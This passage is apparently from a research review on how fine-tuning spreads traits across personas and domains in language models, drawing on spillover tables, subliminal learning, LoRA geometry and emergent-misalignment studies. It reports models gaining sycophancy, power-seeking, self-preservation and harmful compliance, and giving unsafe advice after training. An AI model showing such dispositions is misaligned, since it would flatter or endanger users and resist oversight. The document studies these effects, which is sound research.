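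In the last set of experiments, the researchers used the affinity effect to learn about the Assistant. They generated stories in which a helper owns objects such as a mug or sweatshirt from a university, with a placeholder for the university's name. They filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. When the other person said they were confused, helpers from one group began mentioning otters and helpers from the other began mentioning octopuses. The researchers also made a second dataset with the same stories but with the universities swapped between the two groups, so that once they averaged the results, the university was the only systematic difference between the characters.

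| Model and training | Habit of elite helpers | Habit of non-elite helpers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 7,216 stories | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6, 7,216 stories, learning rate 0.0001 | 44.7% | 13.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6, 2,800 stories seen three times, learning rate 0.0001 | 65.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6, 7,216 stories, learning rate 0.0005 | 26.5% | 23.3% |

In most cases the Assistant took after the elite helpers, and the researchers conclude that the model represents the Assistant as more similar to them. In the earlier experiments, anyone could judge before training that a helpful character was more like the Assistant than a dismissive one, and the researchers tested whether it had more influence. In the university experiments, they instead inferred similarity from influence. If the non-elite helpers had had more influence, the same reasoning would have shown that the Assistant resembles them.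 The university experiments therefore cannot support the claim that similarity predicts transfer, because no outcome could have contradicted it.

In a preliminary test, the researchers found that stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. They suggest that being an AI matters less to a character's influence than one might expect. But someone who had ranked the characters beforehand would probably have put the AIs closest to the Assistant, and would count the result as evidence against the affinity effect.

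Transfer also depends on things other than similarity. In Kimi-K2.6, the gap between elite and non-elite helpers was 31.7 percentage points at the lower learning rate and 3.2 at the higher one, with the same stories. Similarity in the model before training is the same at both rates, so it cannot explain this difference. At the higher rate, the gap between helpful and dismissive characters was about 40 points, so university affiliation seems to have a much weaker or less reliable influence than disposition.

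The choice of animals and the amount of narration affected the gap in GPT-4.1 as well. Richer narration, which mentioned the university about five times per story instead of three, increased the gap from 22 to 28 points for otters and octopuses, but reduced it from 25 to 3 for dolphins and elephants and from 14 to 6 for bees and crows. The elite helpers had more influence in all six comparisons, so their advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. But the size of the gap is a poor measure of how similar the Assistant is to either group.

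The researchers repeated the test with moral beliefs. In these stories, one character argues that the priority should be either protecting future generations or helping people alive today. The table shows how often the models favoured the future in free-form answers, then their probability of recommending a charity focused on it.

| Training | GPT-4.1, answers | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi-K2.6, answers | Kimi-K2.6, charities |
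|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

Both models favoured the future more when its advocates came from elite universities than when its opponents did. However, training on these stories with the universities assigned at random produced most of the change in the charity test. Compared with random assignment, giving the elite universities to advocates of the present did not move Kimi-K2.6 towards their view.

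A model might simply defer to prestigious people. The researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on whether fine-tuned models believed a claim, but its documents did not set two groups against each other. Deference is also a less natural explanation for the otters than for the moral views.

Avoiding this circularity requires a measure of similarity that does not use the outcome of fine-tuning. Before training, researchers could put both kinds of university into the same stories, average the model's activations just after the trigger for each group, and see which average is closer to the activation in an ordinary conversation with the Assistant. Since a guess would be right half the time for one pair of groups, the forecast would have to work for many pairs of characters and habits, including the five rivals. Other possible predictors are position on the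 Assistant Axis and similarity ratings from people who have not seen the results.

Such a comparison is feasible because Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have open weights. For now, the independent evidence about universities is anecdotal. The researchers report that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when they ask where it would have studied.

### Skills learned under another disposition

Developers may want a quirk to stay with one character, but they usually want skills to be available to all characters. Inoculation prompting is useful only if the model keeps what it learned under the special prompt after that prompt is removed. In a preliminary experiment from 2026, researchers fine-tuned the open model gpt-oss-120b on pairs of tasks with opposite answer styles, such as one task answered in bold and another in plain text. They then swapped the styles and measured how much the model's performance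 fell.

They used three tasks:

- chess puzzles
- questions about events in 2024, about half of which came after the model's training data ended
- a puzzle that requires looking up two numbers in a table, subtracting one from the other and looking up the result in a second table. The instructions never mention the subtraction, so the model has to learn it from the examples.

The styles were bold or plain text, hedged or confident wording, and answering with or without written reasoning.

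On the table puzzle and the factual questions, skills carried over almost completely between bold and plain text and between hedged and confident wording. But a model that had learned to answer the factual questions with written reasoning did increasingly worse when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its reasoning. The questions don't require reasoning, so the model had probably come to rely on the written reasoning to answer them.

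Chess was the other exception. The model solved noticeably fewer puzzles in the style it had not trained with, even when the styles differed only in formatting or confidence. Performance in that style improved or levelled off for most of training, then began to fall after about 5,000 steps while performance in the trained style kept rising. The difficulty of chess may explain this, but chess answers were also longer, and three tasks are too few to separate the two explanations.

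The apparent carry-over could also be too high, because the models increasingly ignored the swapped instruction and answered each task in the style they had learned for it. A model that keeps writing in bold when told to write plainly will perform as well as before, but its performance doesn't show whether it has the skill in plain text. The researchers discarded results once fewer than half of the answers followed the instruction, so up to half of the answers in the remaining results could still be in the old style. For chess, this cutoff left only about 1,000 steps of results for bold and plain text and almost none for reasoning.

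Skills may carry over more readily than quirks because the training data contains no counterexamples. The model learned from the stories that helpful and dismissive characters respond differently to the same trigger, but it saw no examples of puzzles being solved badly in plain text. Bold and plain text also barely count as different characters, and the researchers did not measure the distance between the two styles. They tried tying the styles to named characters before the main training, which would have made the comparison closer to the stories, but this did not improve the results.

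## What raising one trait does to 23 others

The effects of training can spread between traits as well as between personas. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured this spillover for 24 traits, including agreeableness, cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking, self-preservation and a tendency to claim sentience. They raised one trait at a time and scored the model on all 24, producing a table with a row for each trait raised and a column for each trait measured. We can test whether the cosine between two trait vectors predicts spillover by comparing the cosines with the numbers in this table.

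### How the table is made

Hunter and colleagues raised traits in four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 answers that show the trait
- GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was a judge model's score for the trait.

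The researchers used all four methods on Qwen3.5-9B, all but system prompts on its base version, and all but examples in the prompt on Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They ran each of the 240 combinations of trait, method and model once, then excluded 24 runs that hardly moved the trait they were meant to raise. These included the fine-tuning runs for agreeableness and caring about the user in both chat models.

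Each trait has at least 100 test questions. The judge model discards answers that give no evidence about the trait and scores the others from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues convert each score s into a fraction q = (s + 0.5)/101 and compute

z(B) = (1/σ) × average of log(q / (1 − q)) over the questions for trait B

The spillover from A to B is the change in this number:

S(A→B) = z(B) after raising A − z(B) before

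The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 89 to 99 counts about five times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. Dividing by σ puts the traits on a common scale, where σ is the standard deviation of the converted scores across the original model and all the models changed by the same method. A spillover of 0.5 means answers moved by half a standard deviation on average. Across the successful runs, the typical spillover was about a quarter of the change in the target trait.

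An answer written to show one trait may also show another, as with the datasets of Chen and colleagues. Hunter and colleagues scored every reference answer on every trait and replaced questions that mixed traits too much, but they acknowledge that no set of answers shows just one trait.

### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

Hunter and colleagues tested forecasts by their Spearman correlation with the measured spillover, leaving out each run's effect on its own trait. For fine-tuning, the results were:

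| Forecast of the spillover from A to B | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for A on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect on B of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for A on the same model | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Effect on B of fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
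| The model's own predictions | about 0.24 |
| The measured effect of B on A | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires fine-tuning another model on the same data. Part of its success may come from the shared data, since any quirk in the 50 answers would affect all three models. A system prompt takes much less compute and does not use those answers. Examples in the prompt worked well for the base model, at 0.67, but poorly for the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.16.

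Claude Opus 5.5 could read the test questions and scoring rubrics but not the results. Hunter and colleagues gave it a different theory of generalisation in each condition, or none, and the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. No theory led to clearly better results than giving it none.

The forecast from human psychology is built from cosines, though not between activations. Claude described each trait by its loadings on six personality factors, then predicted

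S(A→B) = 0.8 × cos(ℓ_A, ℓ_B) × r_A × r_B

where ℓ is a trait's list of loadings and r is smaller for traits without a close human counterpart. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.41 for the pairs most strongly related in people. A model can therefore inherit some human trait structure without following it closely.

### Changes that follow whatever trait is trained

One forecast of how training for trait A affects trait B is the average effect on B of training for the other traits. It ignores which trait was trained, but it did as well as a system prompt written for that trait. This average is the non-specific shift, measured in behaviour. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for other traits raised claims of sentience by an average of 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. It lowered caring about the user by 0.99.

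Neutral training data produced smaller changes. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on three datasets not meant to teach any trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the same three traits changed by 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34. Across all traits and models, these changes correlated at 0.46 with the average spillover from training on traits. Fine-tuning on ordinary text therefore explains only part of the non-specific shift. The trait datasets may have something else in common, such as strongly stated views.

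The model that writes the training answers can also influence the result. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers from three other models. Llama's traits tended to move towards those of the model that wrote the answers. With answers from Qwen3-8B the correlation was 0.90, and with answers from GPT-4.1-mini it was 0.71. Nemotron's answers gave only 0.38, which was no better than chance.

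The non-specific shift made Qwen3.5-9B behave more like its base model, much as Drake and Eberstadt found for activations. Across the 24 traits, the shift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat models, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale.

After subtracting each method's average spillover, Hunter and colleagues found three groups among 19 of the traits. These groups recurred in all three models and accounted for about half the variance. The first contains narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence. The second has agreeableness and caring at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The third contains honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

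### Harmless traits that raise harmful ones

Fine-tuning a model to claim it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, averaged over the three models. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Each of these increases occurred in all three models.

The non-specific shift makes the cooperation result less surprising. If the average fine-tune of Qwen3.5-9B raises harmful compliance by 0.56, much of the 0.84 rise after cooperation training may have little to do with cooperation. Cooperation training also lowered caring about the user by 0.52, which is less than the average fall in Qwen3.5-9B. Isolating the effect of cooperation would require subtracting the average effect on each trait in each model. The total still matters to developers because users encounter the whole change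 in behaviour.

Some of the effects that the human forecast missed were not harmful. For example, fine-tuning a model to be more certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2, while the forecast was for a change of about zero.

### What a symmetric measure cannot predict

The cosine similarity between two trait vectors is the same in both directions, but spillover between the traits can be much larger in one direction than in the other. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12.

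Any spillover table can be split into a symmetric part P and an antisymmetric part Q:

P = [S(A→B) + S(B→A)] / 2

Q = [S(A→B) − S(B→A)] / 2

The effect of A on B is P + Q, and the effect of B on A is P − Q. Suppose raising A raises B by 0.8, and raising B raises A by 0.1. Then P is 0.45 and Q is 0.35. A symmetric predictor gives the same number for both directions. The number with the smallest squared error is 0.45, which is 0.35 too low in one direction and 0.35 too high in the other. Measuring the vectors more accurately would not remove this error.

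Hunter and colleagues tested how symmetric the real tables are by using the effect of B on A to predict the effect of A on B. If B lowered A and they had also trained a model to have less of B, they used the effect from that run with its sign reversed. The correlation was 0.18 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for GRPO.

A correlation of 0.18 does not mean that a symmetric predictor can do no better than 0.18. If the two directions have a correlation of r, the average of the two has a correlation with each direction of

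√((1 + r)/2)

This is the highest correlation that any symmetric predictor can reach over the whole table. It is about 0.77 when r is 0.18 and 0.88 when r is 0.56. These limits are approximate, because the formula is for Pearson correlations and a complete table. They are also too high, because the average of the two measurements includes their unpredictable random errors. Even so, asymmetry alone does not prevent a cosine from being a useful predictor of fine-tuning spillover, though it does prevent a cosine from accurately predicting both directions for pairs like the one in the example.

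The human forecast's correlation with the results was 0.63 for the effects of spitefulness on other traits but −0.26 for the effects of other traits on spitefulness, even though the cosines were the same in both directions.

### Where the asymmetry may come from

Part of the asymmetry may come from the non-specific shift. In the example, suppose that any fine-tuning raises B by 0.7 and leaves A unchanged. Subtracting this shift leaves an effect of 0.1 in both directions. A cosine could then predict this specific effect, and a separate estimate of the non-specific shift could be added to it. Hunter and colleagues do not report the table's symmetry after this subtraction, so the 0.18 applies to total spillover.

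Unequal training could produce the same numbers. If training for A raises A by 3.2 and training for B raises B by only 0.4, then an effect of 0.8 on B and an effect of 0.1 on A are each a quarter of the change in the trained trait. Across the experiments, runs that changed the trained trait more tended to cause more spillover, with a correlation of 0.45. A fair test of symmetry would divide each effect by the change in the trained trait.

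A predictor based on vectors can also be asymmetric. Suppose training for A moves the activations by a vector of length 1, and training for B moves them by a vector of length 2. If the cosine between the vectors is 0.6, the first shift extends 0.6 along B's direction and the second extends 1.2 along A's, so the projections differ even though the cosine is the same in both directions. Comparing training shifts with trait vectors gives another asymmetric measure, because the shift from training for A can be closer to B's trait vector than the shift from training for B is to A's.

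The limits of the scoring scale can also create asymmetry. If nearly every answer already scores 100 for a trait, training can barely raise the score, but training for the opposite trait or for another trait may still lower it. Hunter and colleagues therefore left out mirrored effects close to zero when the trait started near either end of the scale. The correlation of 0.18 already excludes these cases, so scale limits probably do not explain most of the asymmetry.

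Each condition was run once, and random variation between runs weakens any correlation. This effect is probably limited, because the fine-tuning tables for different models had an average correlation of 0.69. If noise were the only reason this figure is below 1, correcting for it would raise the correlation of 0.18 to only 0.26. But the models were trained on the same answers, and a new set of 50 answers for each trait might change the results more than a new run on the old ones.

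### The training method changes the forecast

A predictor computed once from the untrained model gives the same forecast for every training method, but the methods have different effects. When fine-tuning and GRPO were used to train the same traits, the spillover from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.42. A forecast that matched the fine-tuning results perfectly would therefore correlate at 0.42 with the GRPO results. By the same formula as before, a forecast that compromised between the two sets of results could reach a correlation of about 0.84 with each.

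None of the forecasts tested comes close to that limit, so the training method is not yet the main obstacle to better predictions. But a forecast that works well for one method may not work well for another. The mirrored measurement was the worst forecast for fine-tuning but the second-best for GRPO, behind GRPO on other models (0.63).

One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning trains the model to imitate another model's answers, including whatever else those answers contain, while GRPO trains it on its own answers. The projection difference of Chen and colleagues could capture the effect of imitating another model's answers, but GRPO has no fixed dataset to measure before training.

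Hunter and colleagues also see the difference as a problem for a strong version of the persona selection model. If training only selected a character with the target trait, the choice of method should matter less. They think the model is on the right track but far from complete.

### Testing similarity between activations

Hunter and colleagues do not test whether similarity between activations predicts the values in the spillover table. In one of the theories they gave Claude, traits are directions in activation space, and spillover depends on how closely those directions align. But Claude only reasoned from this description and did not measure any vectors.

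They did compare activation shifts in an earlier experiment, with 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base and a slightly different set of traits. For each version, they averaged the change in activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between pairs of shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because of a shared component. After they removed it, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs (p = 0.68). Of six groups of traits found in behaviour, only the empathy group also appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. Layers 18 and 27 gave similar results.

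This is evidence against a simple match between activation shifts and behaviour, but it does not test spillover. The behavioural groups summarise which traits change together across many runs, and the experiment did not compare individual cosines with individual effects. It also used shifts on neutral prompts, which may not bring out the traits.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) directly compares vectors with a transfer table for simpler traits, namely preferences for colours, cities, animals and trees. In subliminal learning, a model with a preference generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and another copy of the model acquires the preference by training on that data. Zhao and Zhong trained a copy for each of 30 preferences in a category and measured how its probability of giving each of the 30 answers changed.

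The effects were often stronger on related preferences than on the intended one. In one case, the original model preferred vermilion, but in the trained copy the log probability of answering "red" rose by 10.89 and that of "vermilion" by only 0.16. This case also shows that similarity can fail to predict direction, since the cosine between red and vermilion doesn't show which will gain at the other's expense.

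Zhao and Zhong compared three main predictors with the table:

- Similarity of outputs measures whether two preferences change the probabilities of the generated numbers in the same way. It is symmetric.
- The cosine compares two kinds of vector. One is the change in activations when the prompt states a preference. The other is a vector that the researchers trained to make the model give a particular answer. It can differ between directions.
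- Steering adds the first kind of vector to the model and measures how the probability of each answer changes.

These are the Pearson correlations for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the training data consisted of numbers:

| Predictor | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of outputs | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Cosine between the two kinds of vector | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
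| Steering | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

In this case, activations from the untrained model predict a good deal of the transfer. The correlations are also harder to explain by a non-specific shift, because Zhao and Zhong first removed the average effect of each training preference and each answer. However, the correlations include each preference's effect on itself. For colours, excluding these self-effects reduced the steering correlation from about 0.8 to 0.74.

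The cosine predicted almost as well as steering in most categories, although steering also depends on how the model responds to the vector. But the correlations vary so much between categories that a result for colours is weak evidence about personality traits. A preference for red is also a much narrower behaviour than agreeableness, and students and teachers in these experiments always started as the same model.

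Zhao and Zhong also found that the non-specific part of the change came first. The original model usually answered "blue". After 43 training steps, blue had become less likely in 29 of 30 models, whatever colour the training favoured, and most other colours had become more likely. Differences between the training colours became clearer later. The correlation between steering and transfer rose from 0.15 at step 43 to 0.74 at step 471, the end of training.

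If personality training follows the same course, Hunter and colleagues may have stopped fine-tuning early enough to exaggerate the non-specific shift. They trained the Qwen models on 50 answers in batches of eight, which gave only six or seven training steps. With longer training, spillover might depend more on the trait, leaving more variation for similarity between vectors to predict.

### The geometry of weight updates

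Researchers can also compare how training changes a model's weights. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained LoRA adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits and treated each adapter as one long vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the adapter that raised a trait always had a negative cosine with the one that lowered it. Some adapters for different traits had high cosines with each other, but the published comparison does not test whether those pairs also had more similar effects on behaviour.

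The behavioural tests again show a shared effect of training. A control adapter, trained not to change any of the five traits, made the model apologise wrongly to users almost as often as the adapter for higher agreeableness did. One principal component of the weights separated the original model from all ten trait adapters. The researchers moved the adapters along this component, hoping to improve them, but this removed the traits. The shared component may therefore be part of how the adapters work.

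*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished and unreviewed draft, extends the approach to 134 traits in Qwen3.5-4B. It reports that traits with similar adapters also have similar activations when the model is prompted to show them, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two sets of centred cosines. Training and prompting used the same trait descriptions, so their wording may account for part of the correlation.

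The project's website, *Personality in weight space*, relates angles to behaviour more directly. The researchers added 72 directions to the model's weights and had a judge model score the results on five personality scales. Directions separated by smaller angles produced more similar scores, with a correlation of 0.65. The website marks this result as superseded because it used an older set of axes. A third of the directions also made the model repeat itself on at least one prompt. The effects of mixing directions were less predictable. In ten mixtures, the combined effect typically differed from the sum of the separate effects by about half that sum.

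Cosines between adapters need careful interpretation because they depend on the random starting point of training. When the draft's researchers retrained 40 traits from a different starting point, the average cosine between two adapters for the same trait was only 0.018, but the cosines among the 40 traits were nearly identical in the two sets, with a correlation of 0.997. The same-trait cosine is low because each starting point confines the adapters to a small part of the weight space, and two such parts barely overlap. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), which studies adapters for tasks instead of traits, reports a cosine of 0.42 between random starts and warns that a low cosine does not prove that adapters work independently.

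Weight updates and activation vectors may resemble each other because trait adapters act much like steering vectors. An adapter normally adds a different amount to the activations for each input. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) replaced this with a fixed addition, computed from the average input, and the adapters kept 88% of their effect on traits. Removing the fixed part instead left 33%. A fixed addition is the same whichever character the model is playing, so a trait learned this way should carry over to other personas unless they respond to it differently.

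## Predicting spread from behaviour and from the layers trained

Forecasting how far a trained behaviour will spread does not require vectors. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) predict how often a fine-tuned model gives unsafe advice in one subject from how often it does so in the subject it trained on. They follow a single persona across subjects, such as medicine and home repair, and do not compare two personas. A forecast based on cosines should still do at least as well as theirs, which needs only two rates and a straight line.

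### The probit line

Each fine-tuned model has an in-domain rate, which is how often it shows the trained behaviour in the training subject, and an out-of-domain rate for each other subject. Mukherjee and colleagues convert both with the probit transform,

z = Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes 2.05. Like the logarithm that Hunter and colleagues use, the transform stretches the ends of the scale. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% would become infinite, so Mukherjee and colleagues first move them slightly inwards. They then fit

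z_out = α + β z_in

to the results of many training runs.

For sycophancy, the fitted line is close to z_out = z_in. A model that flatters users in 90% of its legal answers has a z of 1.28, so its predicted z for financial answers is also 1.28, or 90%.

Unsafe advice spreads less. One of the slopes for going from medical to do-it-yourself (DIY) advice is 0.63. The intercept depends on how the model behaved before training, because a run with a tiny learning rate hardly changes the model and so the line should pass near its starting point. Suppose the original model gives unsafe advice 1% of the time in both subjects, which is a z of −2.33. A line through that point with a slope of 0.63 has an intercept of −2.33 + 0.63 × 2.33 = −0.86. If training raises unsafe medical advice to 90%, the prediction for DIY is

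z_out = −0.86 + 0.63 × 1.28 = −0.05

which converts back to a rate of 48%.

A straight line is what one would expect if training changes a single quantity, such as a general readiness to give unsafe advice. Suppose a model answers a question unsafely when its readiness t exceeds that question's threshold. Thresholds in medicine follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and those in DIY follow one with mean m′ and standard deviation s′. If training that produces a readiness of t in medicine produces ct in DIY, then

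z_in = (t − m)/s and z_out = (ct − m′)/s′

Eliminating t gives a line with slope cs/s′. A steep slope can therefore mean that readiness carries over well (a large c) or that the DIY questions have similar thresholds (a small s′). Other mechanisms could also produce a line, so a good fit does not prove that a single quantity is responsible.

### How well the line predicts

Mukherjee and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Four are transformers from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, and the fifth, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture. They trained the unsafe models on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a novice skateboarder to start with stair sets and skip the protective gear. They trained the sycophantic models on legal or medical answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. A judge model then labelled each answer the trained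 models gave to new questions in up to six subjects.

The learning rate ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models learned almost nothing and others learned the behaviour thoroughly. A single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variance (R² ≥ 0.9) for all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice, and for the four sycophancy pairs in which models trained on legal advice.

A high R² is easier to get when the runs cover such a wide range, since both rates tend to rise as a model learns more. As a stricter test, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four and used the omitted model's in-domain rates to predict its out-of-domain rates. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. It hardly changed when they left out both Qwen models together.

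Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had a negative R², so the line did worse than guessing the omitted model's average rate. The lowest was −6.81, for OLMo 3 trained on sports and tested on cooking. The typical error there was 14.3 percentage points, not much larger than usual, but OLMo's cooking rates probably varied so little between runs that even a moderate error was large by comparison. The median error over all tests was 10.1 points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy, so the two personas are about equally predictable in absolute terms.

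The forecast has an advantage over any score computed before training, because it uses the trained model's in-domain rate. It also needs earlier models with known rates in both subjects. A developer could use it to avoid testing every subject after each run, but not to decide whether to train on a dataset.

The choice of judge strongly affects the rate of unsafe answers but has less effect on the line relating the rates in different domains. Under the stricter scoring from the original study of emergent misalignment, only 4.3% of 547,156 answers counted as unsafe, compared with 25.4% under the main scoring. With full fine-tuning, the rate of unsafe DIY advice still rose linearly with the rate of unsafe medical advice, with slopes between 0.56 and 0.70 across three scoring procedures.

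### Training less, or training differently

Changing the weight decay, the number of training examples or the rank of a LoRA adapter mostly moved models along the same line relating how much of the behaviour they learned to how much it spread. These settings can reduce spread, but mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour.

The LoRA result conflicts with Drake and Eberstadt's experiment on insecure code, where higher ranks generally produced more insecure code but less broad misalignment. If the two had a positive linear relationship, both should have risen. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on bad advice and tested on other advice, which is a smaller change than from code to conversation, and the linear relationship may not hold for the larger change.

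*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also seems to disagree. It reports that stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment entirely in 71% of cases, while the models kept an average of 93% of their performance on the training task. The shape of the line partly explains this. In the example above, reducing unsafe medical advice from 98% to 91% would reduce unsafe DIY advice from 67% to 49%, because a small fall near the top of the scale corresponds to a large change in z. A stricter definition of misalignment could make the remaining misalignment look even smaller. But the line does not predict a fall to zero, so the two results probably also reflect differences in data.

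Deleting certain weights before fine-tuning appears to reduce the spread of a harmful behaviour without preventing the model from learning it. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers used one harmful dataset to identify a small set of weights, deleted them, and fine-tuned the model on that dataset or another. The models still learned the harmful behaviour in the training domain, but emergent misalignment fell substantially in every condition.

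### Which layers change

Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope by training only three consecutive layers. For spread from medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the bottom three layers, which process the input first, and 0.37 when they trained the top three. In between, the slope fell almost steadily as they trained higher layers.

A shallower slope does not guarantee less spread, since the intercept can differ too. If both lines pass through the same starting point of 1%, they give these predictions:

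| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe DIY advice, bottom layers trained | Unsafe DIY advice, top layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 19% | 7% |
| 90% | 48% | 16% |
| 98% | 67% | 24% |

The measured rates show a similar pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues paired bottom-layer and top-layer runs that had in-domain rates within two percentage points of each other and the same settings except for the learning rate. Over all 1,450 comparisons, the out-of-domain rate was a median of only 2 points lower in the top-layer run, partly because many of these models had learned little. When both in-domain rates were at least 50% (376 comparisons), the median reduction was 28 points, and the top-layer run had the lower out-of-domain rate 94% of the time. The median difference was in the same direction in all five models, though Qwen2.5-14B accounted for more than three quarters of the comparisons.

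The effect of depth also appears with harmless behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Training earlier layers again gave steeper slopes. They scored the answers against reference answers, so bias in a judge model cannot explain the result.

Sycophancy is the exception, because its spread did not depend on which layers were trained. The data's format may explain this. In the published examples, the user opens with a name and a belief, as in "Hi, I'm Jason and I believe that", whether the subject is law or medicine. A model could learn to agree with any message of this form, and the cue would be available to every layer. Unsafe advice has no such standard opening. This would also explain a slope near 1, but testing it would require sycophancy data with more varied wording.

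### What a score computed before training can capture

The cosine between two vectors in the untrained model is the same whichever layers a developer later trains. In the table, the same cosine would have to predict both 48% and 16% for models that give unsafe medical advice 90% of the time. A cosine could still rank subjects correctly for one way of training, but predicting how much of a behaviour spreads would also require information about the training.

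Measuring similarity at the layers that will be trained might help predict spread. According to the one-layer argument, training a layer on one input changes its output on another in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs at that layer. If medical and DIY questions become less alike as they pass through the model, training later layers should therefore produce less spread. This is a conjecture. Another possible, less direct explanation is that changes in early layers pass through all the later ones, which may turn a specific change into a general one.

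Even without this refinement, distances in the model before fine-tuning can predict where misbehaviour will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied twelve combinations of model and harmful dataset. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activation at the last token of each of 822 chatbot prompts and measured its cosine distance from the average activation over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harm. Prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers, and the Spearman correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts were not simply the ones that already drew harmful answers.

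This supports the idea that similarity governs spread, but the similarity is between questions put to one persona. The correlation also overstates how well distance predicts the response to an individual prompt, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and correlated the averages of groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They report the layer with the best correlation for each model, although many other layers gave similar results. In every dataset except insecure code, one of the four, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

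Distance was much less useful for predicting harm after small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, but the correlation between distance and harm was between −0.06 and −0.12. For paraphrases, it was between −0.23 and +0.07. Li and colleagues got better correlations, from 0.33 to 0.75, with a direction fitted to the harm scores. But fitting it requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so, like the probit line, it is not available before training.

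They also found that models misbehave differently after fine-tuning than when prompted to be evil. After they trained four models on insecure code, prompts further from the training data tended to produce less harm, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harm on a broader set of prompts. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. They argue that fine-tuning therefore does more than switch the model to a general evil persona. At the least, the fine-tuned behaviour remains tied to the kind of question in the training data, which comparing personas alone would not reveal.

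### Steering at different depths

If adding a direction could substitute for training, adding it at different layers should reproduce the effect of training those layers. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. At each layer, they computed a direction from the difference between the copy's mean activations on bad and good medical advice. They then added each layer's direction to the original model, one layer at a time and scaled to seven strengths, and fitted a line to the in-domain and out-of-domain rates.

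Steering produced the most unsafe advice at intermediate layers, whereas the slope under fine-tuning fell almost steadily from the bottom layers to the top. The steering slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. The lack of a trend is weaker evidence than a clear opposite trend would be, because some slopes were noisy, especially at layers where steering produced little unsafe advice at any strength. The experiment also covers only one model and only the unsafe persona.

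One difference between the two methods is that steering adds the same vector to every input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse when a change in activations can replace a change in weights. To match a fine-tuned model exactly, the addition at a layer has to be

δh(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

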